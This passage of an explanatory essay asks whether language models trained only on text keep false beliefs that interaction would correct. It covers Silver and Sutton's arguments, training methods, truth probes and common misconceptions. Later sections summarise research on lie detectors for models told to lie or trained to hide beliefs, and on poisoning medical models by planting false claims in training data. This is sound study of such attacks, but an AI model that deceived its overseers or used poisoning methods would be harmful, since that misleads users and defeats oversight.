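# Whether language models trained only on text keep false beliefs that interaction would correct

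## The claim and the training methods it concerns

A large language model is a neural network that first learns to predict how a text continues. Its developers train it on a very large collection of human writing, some of which is false. Some researchers hold that the model absorbs the falsehoods with everything else and cannot identify them until it acts on something outside the text and sees what happens. Others hold that text records so much of what people have seen, measured and tried that a good enough predictor can work out where its sources are wrong.

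David Silver, who headed reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind and led the work on the game-playing program AlphaZero, presented the claim as a thought experiment in an interview that WIRED published on 27 April 2026. He said that a language model released in a society that thinks the Earth is flat would stay a flat-earther unless it could interact with the world. Interacting here means acting in an environment (a game, a simulator, a laboratory or the world itself) and receiving an observation or reward that depends on the action. In *The Shape of the Ask*, the blogger rustj reads the interview as a restatement of Silver's older view that dependence on human data fundamentally limits language models.

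The example leaves open what the flat-earthers have written down, which affects whether a model could work out that the Earth is round. If their libraries contain only assertions that the Earth is flat, a model has no evidence to reason from. If the libraries also contain ships' logs, star tables and records of when the same eclipse was seen in distant cities, the text includes evidence for a round Earth, even though nobody has drawn that conclusion. Past societies left both kinds of writing, and researchers have built a real version of the thought experiment by training models only on text from before a chosen year.

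### From verification to experience

Silver's argument goes back to his former teacher Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. In *Verification, The Key to AI*, Sutton (2001) proposed the "verification principle" that an AI system can acquire knowledge and keep it correct only as far as it can check that knowledge itself. He had in mind databases such as Cyc, a project to codify everyday knowledge by hand. Its builders could enter the statement that birds have wings, but the program had no way to check it. People therefore had to find every error, and Sutton concluded that such a system could never grow beyond what people could monitor and understand.

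His counterexample was the chess computer Deep Blue, which searched through possible continuations and so could check for itself whether a move was good. Even Deep Blue relied on some knowledge it had not checked, since people had tuned the function that scored its positions. The backgammon program TD-Gammon improved its own scoring function.

In a note dated a day earlier, Sutton (2001) distinguished verification from mere contact with the world. A typical robot of the time might have a camera and a routine that recognises doorways, but if it labelled something a doorway and then could not get through, it would not detect the failure or use it to correct later judgements. A chair detector has the same weakness as long as people must say which objects are chairs. A robot that can try to sit, and measure whether it succeeded, can maintain its own category of things to sit on. Besides sensors,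 a robot needs a test its judgements can fail and a way to learn from the result.

Sutton's complaint about Cyc applies fairly well to language models, because their facts also come from people, even though nobody types them in one at a time. The argument that a system needs an outside world applies less well. Deep Blue verified its moves by computation alone, within rules its programmers had supplied, and a language model that reasons at length might verify some of its claims in the same way. Sutton accepts this for mathematics, which he regards as close to ordinary planning, but denies it for empirical matters such as the shape of the Earth, where he thinks a system has to learn the consequences of actions.

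Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, applied the idea directly to language models. They imagine an agent that learned to reason from the human thoughts and expert answers of its time. Five thousand years ago, it might have explained a physical problem through animism, the belief that natural things have spirits. A thousand years ago it might have reasoned in theistic terms, three hundred years ago in terms of Newtonian mechanics, and fifty years ago in terms of quantum mechanics. Silver and Sutton write that people moved beyond each way of thinking by forming hypotheses, running experiments and revising their principles, and that an agent needs the same contact with reality. Without it, even a sophisticated agent "will become an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

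This list treats holding false beliefs and lacking later discoveries as one failing, but they are better kept separate. Animism is false. Newtonian mechanics is an excellent approximation over a wide range, and physicists still use quantum mechanics, so an agent stuck with the physics of fifty years ago would mainly lack later discoveries. Much of the chapter is about that lack. Silver and Sutton want agents that discover what no human knows, and they argue that human data limit this. They may be right about the limit, but a model that couldn't make new discoveries could still be able to drop an error that the rest of its reading contradicts. The history also supports their argument less than it first appears to, because most of the people who abandoned the old physics had read about the experiments that overturned it and had not run them.

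Sutton later went further, denying in a September 2025 interview that language models have a model of the world at all. In the interview, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published as *Richard Sutton*, he argued that they can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. In his view, a system that predicts events has ground truth because its predictions can be checked against what happens. A language model in conversation has no ground truth, because nothing in its design defines the right thing to say, and an unexpected reply does not change the model.

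Patel objected that next-token prediction is exactly this, a guess followed by an update when the result is unexpected. Sutton answered that the next token is what the model should say and does not show how the world would respond. Both have a point. During the first stage of training, a model does make guesses that can turn out wrong, and it changes when they do. But each guess is checked against the word the author wrote, whether or not the author was right.

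By 2026 Silver and Sutton had both started companies based on these ideas. Silver left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, as Kahn (2026) reported in January in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves to found his own AI*. Two of its investors, Huang and Lin, summarize its method in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* as "No pre-training. No imitation." Sutton left the games programmer John Carmack's company Keen in July, according to Constantin (2026) in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*. His new firm, Oak Lab, plans to build agents that learn continually. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* connects the firm with his argument in June that generative AI imitates well but cannot evaluate its own outputs. The claim's best-known advocates now have a financial stake in whether it is true, as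 do many of the people who build language models and reject it.

Sutton gives the plainest recent version of his view in *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast with him and his co-founder. He asks what keeps the knowledge in a system correct, and answers that for a large language model, people did a lot of further training, made sure the knowledge was correct, and then froze it. This is the same complaint as the one about Cyc, except that people put the knowledge into the model by training it rather than by typing it in.

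### The case that prediction is enough

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has given the best-known argument on the other side. He argues that to predict text very well, a model has to represent the reality that led people to write it. His example is a detective novel that breaks off just as the detective is about to name the culprit. A model can use grammar to predict that the next word is a name, but to do better than guess among the names, it has to keep track of who was where and whose story does not fit.

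The same argument applies to the flat-earthers. Their merchants write letters giving sailing times between distant ports, and no flat map fits all of those times if the routes are long enough. A model that represented the ports as points on a sphere would predict the letters a little better, and training favours whatever predicts better, regardless of what the merchants believe. But the model might still answer "flat" if someone asked it the shape of the Earth, because that is what people in that society write when the question comes up. It is hard to say whether a model that has the right geometry internally but gives the wrong answer is a flat-earther.

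Patel made a version of this argument to Sutton, saying that a system would have to build a world model to emulate trillions of tokens of internet text. Research that Quanta Magazine covered in January 2026 offers some indirect support. The researchers argue that vision models and language models may be converging on a single way to represent the world as they grow more powerful. If so, text carries much of the structure that images carry. But two models could represent how cats relate to dogs, or red to orange, in the same way and still differ on a question that most writers get wrong.

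Patel also offered Sutton a compromise. Text might give a model a starting point good enough that it sometimes succeeds when it begins to act, and the model could then learn the rest from experience. Sutton rejected this too, because he thinks a starting belief must be about some truth, and he sees no truth in the language-model framework for it to be about. This seems too strong. A map drawn by strangers can be useful to a traveller even if the strangers had no way to test it. But accepting the compromise means accepting a large part of Silver's claim, since it leaves experience to correct the errors in the starting point.

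### How developers train a language model

Both camps are talking about more than one kind of training. Developers train a model in several stages, each with its own criterion for success.

**Pretraining** is the first and largest stage. Developers cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. For a text x₁, x₂, …, x_T the loss is

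L(θ) = −Σₜ log pθ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where θ stands for the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and pθ is the probability that the network gave to the token that in fact came next. Training changes the weights so as to lower this sum over the whole collection.

Suppose that in the flat-earthers' writings "The Earth is" is followed by "flat" in 95 cases out of 100 and by "round" in the other five, with nothing else in the passage to tell the cases apart. The average loss on that token is lowest, at about 0.20 with natural logarithms, when the model gives "flat" a probability of 0.95. If the model reversed the two probabilities, its loss would be about 2.85. The loss doesn't depend on the Earth's actual shape. Using context can lower it, though, so if the text showed that all five "round" cases came from astronomers, the model would learn to expect "round" from astronomers.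 A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model.

Everything after pretraining is post-training, which usually begins with **example answers**. People write or select good responses to a range of requests, and developers train the model to predict those responses with the same loss as in pretraining. This teaches a base model to answer a question instead of continuing it with more questions. The model is still learning from text that it did not cause and cannot test. If the people writing the examples believed the Earth was flat, their examples would reflect that belief.

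**Human-preference training** replaces the examples with comparisons. A rater sees two answers, a and b, and picks the better one. Developers fit a second network, the reward model, which gives each answer a score r, so that the probability of a rater preferring a to b is

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a))).

They then adjust the language model to produce answers with high scores, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. This is reinforcement learning in the technical sense, because the model produces an output and the reward makes that output more or less likely in future. Silver and Sutton say that this does not give the model the kind of experience Silver asks for, because the rater judges an answer without seeing what comes of it. They call this "human prejudgement". An expert who approves of a cake recipe after reading it gives a prejudgement, while a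 user who bakes the cake and reports that it tasted bad gives what they call a grounded reward, even though a human supplies it. By this standard, a rater who believes the earth is flat and marks down the answer "round" teaches the model what raters approve of, not what shape the earth is.

**Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards** takes the opinion out. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each attempt, and the reward R is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. In the simplest version, developers move the weights in the direction

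R · ∇θ log pθ(y | x),

averaged over many attempts y at the problem x. A successful attempt thus becomes more probable, and a failed one contributes nothing. (In practice developers often subtract the average reward first, so that failures push their own probability down.) Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for formal mathematics. It started from around a hundred thousand formal proofs by people and generated a hundred million more by working against a proof checker.

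How far such a reward escapes human error depends on where the check comes from. A proof checker or a software test can reject an answer regardless of what anyone believes, but an answer key can contain its writer's mistakes. Wei observes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that a competition problem is trivial to check with the key at hand, and relying on the key does little harm in mathematics. A geography key written by people who believe the earth is flat, however, would reward "flat" every time, even if the program comparing the answers worked perfectly. Other claims have no quick check at all. Wei's example is a diet of bison and broccoli, which anyone can propose in a sentence but would take years to test.

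**Tool use** lets a model run code, call a program or operate a computer partway through an answer, and read the result. Models first learned this largely from human examples, according to Silver and Sutton, and coding systems now build increasingly on execution feedback, meaning the results of running their code. Tools differ greatly in what our flat-earth model could learn from them. A search engine would return more pages by flat-earthers. A code interpreter would let the model check whether a table of sailing times is consistent with a flat map. A remotely operated telescope, which Silver and Sutton mention as a possible instrument for a scientific agent, could show it the curved edge of the Earth's shadow on the Moon.

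Developers may train a model on a tool's result, which changes its weights, or the result may only enter the context, the text available to the model during one session. Silver and Sutton count both as learning, since a footnote in their chapter allows adaptation "in-context based on feedback from the environment". Sutton is stricter in the later Sequoia interview, where he denies that current assistants learn in use because "their weights never change". Javed, his co-founder, allows exceptions, such as the code-completion model of the editor Cursor, which its makers update on batches of data from many users. If the flat-earth model looks through the telescope and answers "round" for the rest of the session, then answers "flat" to the next user, it has revised its belief by the chapter's definition but has learned nothing by Sutton's later one.

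### Base models and finished systems

The frontier models of 2026 go through all of these stages. Patel's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* describes the laboratories' current bet as training on millions of verifiable tasks across thousands of environments. Sutskever has said that companies now use more computing power for reinforcement learning than for pretraining, although *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* reports that he was going by what people say on Twitter. If Silver's claim is about training on text alone, it therefore describes base models and models further trained only on example answers and human ratings. Evidence about these models does not settle whether the claim also holds for finished systems, or vice versa.

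A finished system has had experience of a rather narrow kind. Patel argues that a task is good training material only if its outcome can be verified and developers can run it thousands of times in parallel on identical, replayable copies of the environment. They can copy a software repository this way, but they cannot send a thousand agents through the checkout of a real online shop. Physical experiments are harder still. *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science* (Harris, 2025) describes a panel at which the particle physicist Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad considered letting an agent learn by experience to steer the proton beam at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. One mistake would melt the beam pipe. Silver, on the same panel, agreed that trial and error belongs where mistakes are small. So a model may have used an enormous amount of computation on interaction, nearly all of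 it with code and mathematics, without encountering anything that bears on the shape of the Earth or on most other things people get wrong.

### The argument in four premises

Silver's conclusion needs more than the observation that people write false things. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. Text contains falsehoods, and training by prediction rewards a model for reproducing them.
2. Text does not show which of its statements are the false ones.
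3. Acting in an environment supplies the missing evidence.
4. A model exposed to that evidence gives up the false belief.

The loss formula makes the first premise hard to deny, but it doesn't settle whether a model that reproduces a falsehood also believes it. A base model can complete a flat-earther's speech, just as an actor can deliver one, without relying on its claims for anything else.

Sutton and Sutskever disagree mostly about the second premise. It is more plausible as a claim about beliefs that nearly everyone in a society shares and nobody has thought to check than as a claim about all text. If it means that text never exposes its own errors, it is plainly wrong about ordinary libraries, which are full of corrections, retractions and quarrels. Silver's example involves a widely shared, unchecked belief, so it doesn't show how a model handles the errors of a society that argues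 about them in print.

The third premise can be true even if acting is unnecessary. Someone can watch a lunar eclipse without affecting it, and a written report of the eclipse may serve a reader almost as well. Silver's "unless" holds only if some false beliefs can't be corrected by either reading or passive observation, and it is an open question how many of the false beliefs people write down are of this kind.

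Silver and Sutton say least about the fourth premise. They seem to assume that an agent that can test its inherited assumptions will discard the bad ones, and the history of science gives some support to this. But an agent can also explain away observations that contradict its beliefs, or learn from rewards which answers score well without changing what it treats as true. Someone who believes the earth is flat, for example, can learn to navigate a harbour without giving up that belief.

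## What counts as a false belief in a language model

A wrong answer is weak evidence of a false belief. Suppose someone asks a language model which country lies south of Rwanda, and it answers "Uganda", which lies to the north. The correct answer is Burundi. The model may have a false belief about where these countries are. But it may also be guessing, continuing the words of a character who would make this mistake, or answering wrongly for some other reason despite having a correct belief. Silver's claim is about models that have false beliefs, so counting wrong answers alone doesn't test it.

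### Four ways to answer "Uganda"

A model with a stable false belief gives the same wrong answer when the question is reworded, and relies on that answer in other tasks. For example, a model might say that Rwanda is north of Uganda however the question is worded, and send a driver south when planning a route from Kigali, the Rwandan capital, to Kampala in Uganda. Researchers can therefore test for a stable false belief by rewording the question, asking about something that follows from the answer, and setting a task that depends on the answer.

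A model that has learned nothing about Rwanda's neighbours still assigns a probability to every possible next word, and it will probably favour the names of African countries. If it produces "Uganda" for this reason, the answer is a hallucination, a plausible and specific falsehood that fills a gap in the model's knowledge. Asking the question many times usually exposes a guess, because "Uganda" will alternate with "Tanzania" and "Kenya". This works only if the model picks its words at random according to their probabilities. Researchers often make a model take the most probable word every time, and then it repeats a guess with a probability of 30 percent as consistently as an answer with 99 percent.

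Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, propose a way to measure how strongly a model believes a proposition p. They ask the model whether p is the case, add up the probabilities of all the replies that assent, a(p), and of all those that dissent, d(p), and define the strength of belief as

cr(p) = a(p) / (a(p) + d(p)).

Suppose the question is whether Uganda is south of Rwanda, and the model gives a probability of 0.30 to "yes" and its equivalents, 0.10 to "no" and its equivalents, and 0.60 to evasions. The strength of belief is then 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10) = 0.75, because the formula ignores the evasions. A model that tends to agree would score high on this question and its opposite, so it helps to ask both. Hofweber and colleagues add that the measure fails for a model that lies.

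A model that has the map right may still answer "Uganda" because its instructions or its training favour the wrong answer. An experimenter can detect this by removing the incentive and asking again. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) relies on a dataset that applies this test by counting a reply as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and got wrong a statement that it otherwise gets right. The incentive can be less obvious than an instruction. Marks and Tegmark's *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) cites a 2022 finding by Perez and colleagues that assistants produced more falsehoods after reading a biography that presented the user as less educated. But the test can't catch a model that conceals what it has learned in every condition the experimenter tries, which is one reason researchers want to read beliefs from a model's internal activations.

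Imitation is hardest to rule out in a base model, because nearly every text it continues has an implied author. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, illustrates this with an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe a set of propositions A, a third believe a set B, and the rest believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article has one author and doesn't state that author's type. Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 such articles. Of the articles it generated, 31 percent fitted an A-type author, 33 percent a B-type author, and 36 percent only an author who believed everything. Early in an article, a simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state with 98 percent accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for A-type articles, it produced A-type propositions 89 percent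 of the time.

It would be odd to ask whether this network believes A, because it has learned what A-type authors write and how to recognise one. We can test for imitation by changing the implied author and seeing whether the answer changes. Andreas cites an experiment on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people on the internet mostly answer wrongly. The model gave truthful answers about 38 percent of the time with an ordinary prompt, 58 percent when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith, and less than 20 percent when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. The prompts held no information about the test questions, so the model must already have learned the truthful answers it gave only as Professor Smith. The 42 percent it still got wrong could reflect false beliefs, guesses or a poor prompt.

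### Whether a base model can believe anything

The Rwanda question comes from *Talking About Large Language Models*, where Shanahan (2022) uses it to argue that a base model has no beliefs, true or false. He says that even when the model correctly produces "Burundi", it has only captured which word is likely to come next. It also gives "little" a high probability after "Twinkle, twinkle", and nobody would call that knowledge. People can check what they say against something outside themselves by looking, consulting a book or arguing with one another, but a base model cannot. For Shanahan, something can have beliefs about the world only if it can update them in light of evidence from that world.

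He later explained, in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), that he meant this as a point about how to use the word "belief", not as metaphysics. The word belongs to situations such as a person walking over to a pot, finding out whether it is full of water, and then acting and speaking accordingly. A base model is far from this. A chat program is a little closer, and a system that takes in images, retrieves web pages, runs code or moves a robot is closer still, so the word needs fewer caveats. The tool-using systems of 2026 would belong to this last group.

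This resembles Silver's argument but also creates a problem for it, because if a model trained only on text has no beliefs, it cannot keep false ones.

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) object that the argument from sequence prediction confuses the goal of training with how a model achieves it. Evolution selects for reproduction, yet people track the truth in some domains as a by-product. A model might likewise track the truth because doing so helps it predict text. I don't think the training objective alone rules this out.

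The objection doesn't apply to Shanahan's other requirement, that a believer be able to update on evidence from the world. That requirement, however, decides too much in advance. Experiments can test whether a model revises what it treats as true when it meets contrary evidence, but only if "belief" can refer to something the model fails to revise.

Hofweber and colleagues also deny that pretraining alone produces beliefs, but for a different reason. They grant that a base model may represent the world, but doubt that any of its representations has truth as its standard of correctness. Someone who falsely believes they are the head chef of a French restaurant has made a mistake, but someone who only imagines it has not. In a base model, a representation succeeds if it helps to predict the training text, and a false but simpler picture of the world might help more than a true one. By this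 standard, a base model trained on text written mostly by flat-earthers makes no mistake when it predicts "flat" as the Earth's shape.

Later training may change the standard. Hofweber and colleagues argue that if raters reward truthful answers, the model's internal states can acquire the function of being truthful and so become beliefs. Adding a camera might have the same effect, as might pretraining on text that developers selected because it was true. Shanahan doubts that raters can give the states this function, and Hofweber and colleagues partly concede the point, because raters reward what they believe. Raters who think the Earth is flat would reward a model for saying so.

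A stronger objection is that this account can treat identical models differently. Suppose two developers train identical models on the same true sentences, which one developer chose because they were true and the other chose by luck. On this account the first model may have beliefs and the second does not, although they have the same weights and give the same answers. No test of the models could reveal this difference, so it is of little help in predicting whether either would correct an error. The account isn't absurd, since biologists also assign functions by history and say that a heart is for pumping because of what it was selected to do.

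In *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021) look at whether a model's answers are consistent, rather than whether they are correct. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who thought it reasonable to credit a raccoon with beliefs because doing so helps people predict what it will do. On this view, if a model has a belief, its answers should stay the same when a question is paraphrased and fit what the belief entails. Changing the belief should leave unrelated beliefs unchanged.

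Hase and colleagues tested models of about 100 million parameters, which they had trained further to answer questions and judge claims. The models gave the same answer to paraphrases of a question 69.5 percent of the time on one set of questions, and only 25.8 percent of the time on another. When the models accepted a fact, such as that a viper is a vertebrate, they were right about a consequence, such as that a viper has a brain, 85.6 percent of the time. A model that denies that a viper has a brain should also deny that it is a vertebrate, but the models followed this pattern only 16.5 percent of the time. After the best editing method had changed one answer about a person, the models kept their answer to an unrelated question about the same person less than half the time.

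These models are tiny by current standards, so their scores are weak evidence about systems of 2026. On the easier set of questions, answers to paraphrases agreed 91.8 percent of the time when the model's original answer was right and 61.4 percent when it was wrong. Many of the wrong answers were therefore not stable enough to count as false beliefs.

Andreas objects to searching for a language model's beliefs. Its training text comes from people who contradict one another, so he sees no reason to expect the model as a whole to hold a belief about any given proposition. He attributes beliefs only to the individual authors it models. His argument is convincing for questions on which authors disagree. It matters less where nearly all of them agree, as in Silver's society of flat-earthers, because an error they all share will appear whichever author the model imitates. It also matters less after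 post-training, which gives the model one character to play by default, the assistant.

### What a belief would look like inside a model

Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that behaviour alone can reveal a model's beliefs. Economists can find out what people believe by offering them bets, but a model can't collect winnings. Researchers can, however, inspect and alter everything inside a model, so Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking for an internal representation that marks sentences as true or false and that the model uses in generating text. They give four requirements, which a representation can meet to varying degrees.

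To be accurate, the representation must be right about most of the settled facts the model has had a good chance to learn. A feature that separates sentences about cities from sentences about animals would fail this test, because each group contains both true and false sentences.

Coherence requires labeling "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" both true or both false, and giving a sentence and its negation opposite labels. A feature that tracks whether two names often occur together might look accurate on simple sentences but fail the negation requirement, because it would label both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true.

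Uniformity requires that the same way of reading the representation work across subjects. Marks and Tegmark found that LLaMA-2-13B, Meta's 13-billion-parameter model, did not meet this requirement. Its activations separated true from false sentences of the form "x is larger than y" along one direction, and did the same for "x is smaller than y" along the opposite direction. A method that learned to read the "larger" sentences would therefore label true "smaller" sentences as false and false ones as true. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the two directions matched.

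The use requirement is that the representation affects what the model does. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, a buyer who wants to save money asks whether to get a record player for $50 or a similar one for $75. An experimenter shifts the model's representation of "75 is bigger than 50" towards false. If the model now recommends the $75 player because it is cheaper, it was using that representation. If its advice stays the same, the representation fails the requirement, however well it separates true sentences from false ones.

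The accuracy requirement seems to make false beliefs harder to find. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that a model's beliefs be reasonable given its evidence, since whoever chooses the training text could trick a model into terrible beliefs. They decided against this because reasonableness is much harder to test than truth, but they allow that it might suit models trained on specially chosen text. A model trained by flat-earthers would be one of these. They also suggest a way around the problem, which is to find the representation using plain facts first and then use it to look for systematic errors. With the flat-earthers' model, a researcher might start with whether salt dissolves in water and which of two ports is nearer, then turn to the shape of the Earth.

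### Truth probes

A truth probe is the usual tool for finding such a representation. The researcher collects sentences labelled true or false, runs each through the model, and records the activations, the numbers the model computes at a particular layer. A small classifier, the probe, then learns to predict the labels from the activations alone. The researcher tests it on sentences about new topics, because a probe that has only learned which cities are in which countries will do badly on sentences about animals or companies.

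Azaria and Mitchell built an influential probe of this kind in 2023. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes how they took activations from five layers of two models with about seven billion parameters each, trained a small neural network on five topics, and tested it on a topic they had held back. According to *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), the probe was right 71 percent of the time, while the model was right 53 percent of the time when asked directly whether a sentence was true, after five worked examples. The activations seemed to carry information about truth that was missing from the model's answers.

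Levinstein and Herrmann then noticed that the data contained no negated sentences, such as "Penguins cannot fly". When they added negated sentences to a set of common facts, the probe's accuracy fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent, even after some training on other negated sentences. They concluded that the probe had learned to detect something other than truth that coincides with it in simple affirmative sentences. Many properties fit that description. For example, settled facts are usually easy to verify online and believed by most Westerners, so a probe trained on them could be tracking either property instead. This is especially damaging for the study of shared errors, which are widely believed but false.

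Marks and Tegmark designed their experiments with this criticism in mind. They first looked for the activations that affect a model's verdict. They gave the model the false sentence that Chicago is in Canada and asked whether it was true. Then they replaced "Chicago" with "Toronto", which makes the sentence true, and copied activations from the Toronto run into the Chicago run, one position and layer at a time. Some of the copies that pushed the verdict towards "true" came from the sentence's last word and full stop, so Marks and Tegmark trained their probes there.

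Their simplest probe is a direction in the space of activations,

θ = μ₊ − μ₋,

where μ₊ is the average activation for true sentences and μ₋ the average for false ones. The further a new activation lies along θ, the more likely the probe rates the sentence to be true. These probes generalised about as well as more elaborate ones. Adding or subtracting along such directions could also make a model treat false sentences as true and the reverse, which is evidence of use as well as accuracy.

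To check that the probes weren't just detecting probable text, Marks and Tegmark included negated sentences, which can be probable but false. For example, LLaMA-2-70B rated "France" the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in". They concluded that large enough models represent the truth of simple factual statements along a direction, though the directions for different kinds of sentence were often, but not always, aligned. According to the summary in *Truth is Universal* (2024), a linear probe trained on both affirmative and negated sentences about one topic worked on other topics, but one trained only on affirmative sentences failed on negated ones. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) uses a toy model to show one way such a direction can arise during training.

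In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested whether eight existing probes still flag falsehoods when a model plays a character who believes them. They had three models answer questions as 15 characters with false views, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and an astronomer who follows Ptolemy. They defined a model's default belief as the position that its ordinary assistant character states consistently when it has no incentive to lie, and checked for consistency by sampling five answers to each question.

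Many of the probes failed, especially when von Klinski and colleagues placed the true and the false answer under the same character's instructions, so that the instructions didn't reveal which answer was true. Further tests suggested why. In one, the model had to put a sum in square brackets, and the experimenters offered it the correct answer in round brackets and a wrong answer in square ones. A probe that had learned to detect whether an answer follows instructions would score the wrong answer higher. Other tests checked whether probes track the more probable answer or the character's private opinion. Every existing probe failed at least one of these tests. A new probe passed them all, but its designers had also designed the tests, and its training data included correct and incorrect answers that conflicted with instructions. The study also dropped every question that the assistant got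 wrong by default, so it shows how well probes recover true beliefs behind false statements, but not whether they can identify a false belief.

Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, studied a harder case, 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs. Cooney confirmed that the beliefs appeared in the models' written reasoning and carried over to new tasks. Two activation probes and a detector based on word probabilities had worked on models that were only told to lie, especially the more capable ones, but all three did much worse on the 13 trained models. A judge that read the written reasoning still reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had selected for beliefs that showed up there. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what models believe.

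### The definition used from here on

From here on, a false belief is a false proposition that a model consistently treats as true across different wordings, inferences and decisions. Consistency comes in degrees, so a model can hold a belief more or less firmly. The same tests apply to claims that researchers implant. Probe results can support the claim that a model holds a belief, but given the 2026 results, they can't establish it without evidence from the model's behaviour.

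A finished assistant's wrong answer counts as a false belief only if the assistant gives it in its default character, with no incentive to deceive. A base model has no default character, so its error has to persist across different implied authors, including some who should know better. If the model answers "Uganda" but switches to "Burundi" when the text appears to come from a geographer, then "Uganda" was an imitation of a less informed author.

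The definition requires neither contact with the world nor a standard of truth acquired in training. It therefore allows a text-only model to have false beliefs, as Silver's claim requires, without assuming that the model can't correct them. Under this definition, the model that represents its ports on a sphere has no consistent belief about the Earth's shape if it plans voyages on a round Earth but says the Earth is flat whenever someone asks. Getting it to say "round" would not by itself show that it had revised a belief.

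## How training on text produces false beliefs

Training a model to predict text rewards it for repeating what people write, even when it is false, which explains why models give false answers. Whether they also form false beliefs, which persist when a question is reworded and guide decisions, depends partly on the source of the errors. Many people may have written down the same misconception, or someone may have deliberately put a falsehood in the training text. The text may also omit a fact, so that the model has to guess, or include one that is now out of date.

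### Common misconceptions

Some falsehoods are so common in writing that a model that predicts text well should repeat them. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) calls these "imitative falsehoods" and distinguishes them from mistakes that come from learning too little. When asked for 1241 × 123, OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 answered 14,812 instead of 152,643. Hardly anyone writes that answer, so a model that predicted its training text better would make this mistake less often. GPT-3 also said that cracking your knuckles can lead to arthritis, but people do write this, so a better predictor should say it more often.

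TruthfulQA, by Lin and colleagues, contains 817 questions that some people would get wrong, in 38 categories including health, law and conspiracy theories. They tried the first batch on the largest version of GPT-3, threw out the questions it consistently answered correctly, and kept 437. They wrote the other 380 without trying them on the model. A low score therefore doesn't measure how often a model repeats misconceptions in general, because they selected many of the questions using GPT-3's mistakes.

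At best, GPT-3 was truthful on 58 percent of the questions. A single human participant, who answered 250 of the questions with internet access, which GPT-3 lacked, was truthful on 94 percent. Lin and colleagues counted "no comment" as truthful. When answers had to be both true and informative, GPT-3 scored 21 percent and the participant 87 percent. Changing the prompt had a large effect on how often GPT-3's answers were true, but not on how often they were both true and informative. The extra truthful answers it gave as Professor Smith were therefore mostly noncommittal, which makes them weaker evidence that GPT-3 had learned the truth and was imitating less informed authors.

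Larger models generally did worse. The largest GPT-Neo/J model was 17 percent less truthful than one about 60 times smaller in the same family. When Lin and colleagues asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered that you smash a mirror, and the largest said you get seven years of bad luck. Small models were sometimes truthful only because they said so little. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, which didn't allow vague replies, and they did better on similarly worded questions that involved no misconception. I think this favours imitation as the explanation. The selection of questions made the largest GPT-3 look worse, but it can't so easily explain the same trend in GPT-Neo/J.

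Three of the four model families in the study were base models, none newer than 2021, and developers have since found ways to reduce such errors. Lin and colleagues added results for several newer systems, including InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on human ratings, and WebGPT, which could search the web. These systems did better but remained far below the human score. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) lists common misconceptions and conspiracy theories among the errors that post-training reduces. However, a recent model's high score is hard to interpret because the questions and reference answers have been public for years and may be in its training data.

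### Planted and retracted text

Deliberate falsehoods may affect a model even when they make up far less of its training text than widely believed misconceptions do. Alber, Yang and Alyakin (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, simulated an attacker who puts false medical claims into The Pile, a public dataset of about 800 gigabytes that developers have used for pretraining. According to NYU Langone, the researchers' institution, corrupting 0.001 percent of the training data significantly increased the risk of medical harm. In The Pile, that percentage is about eight megabytes of text, or somewhat more than a million words.

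The researchers put the false claims in these models' training data. The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* counts medical terms in The Pile, and the counts suggest why so little text might be enough. Depression, strokes and blood pressure come up often, but the names of specific medications are among the rarest terms. A modest number of false pages about an obscure drug could therefore make up a large share of the training text about it. However, a rise in harmful answers doesn't show that the models held the planted claims consistently.

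It is less clear how an invented disease got into chatbots' answers. In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, made up a condition called bixonimania and uploaded two fake studies of it to a server for papers not yet peer reviewed. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes the hoax as painfully obvious. ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all presented the condition as real, according to the OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026). Feltman explains in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that a chatbot might suggest bixonimania to a user who complained of sore, itchy eyes after too much time at a screen.

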